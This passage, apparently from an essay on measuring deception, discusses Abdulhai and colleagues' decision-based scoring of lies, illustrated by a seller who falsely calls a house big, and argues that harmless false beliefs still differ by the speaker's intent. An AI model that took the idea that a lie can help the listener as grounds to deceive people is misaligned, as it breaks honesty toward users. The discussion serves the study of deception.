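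Abdulhai and colleagues describe how a lie can help the listener. A buyer needs many bedrooms, and a seller falsely tells her that a small house with many bedrooms is big. She infers that it has plenty of bedrooms and goes to see it, as she would have done with all the facts. A true statement could also mislead her, for example if the seller mentioned a large number of bathrooms and she then expected bedrooms that don't exist. Abdulhai and colleagues left such connections between features out of their tasks because human raters would have found them hard to judge. A decision-based score is easy to compute in these cases because it depends only on the buyer's choice and what the house is worth to her.

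But a false belief isn't innocent just because it did no harm. A physics teacher may give beginners a simplified picture of the atom as a step towards a better one. Another teacher could use the same words to keep students ignorant and dependent on private lessons. On the day of the lesson, both classes have the same false beliefs and would make the same choices. The teachers differ in why they said it, and perhaps in what they do when a student starts asking questions.
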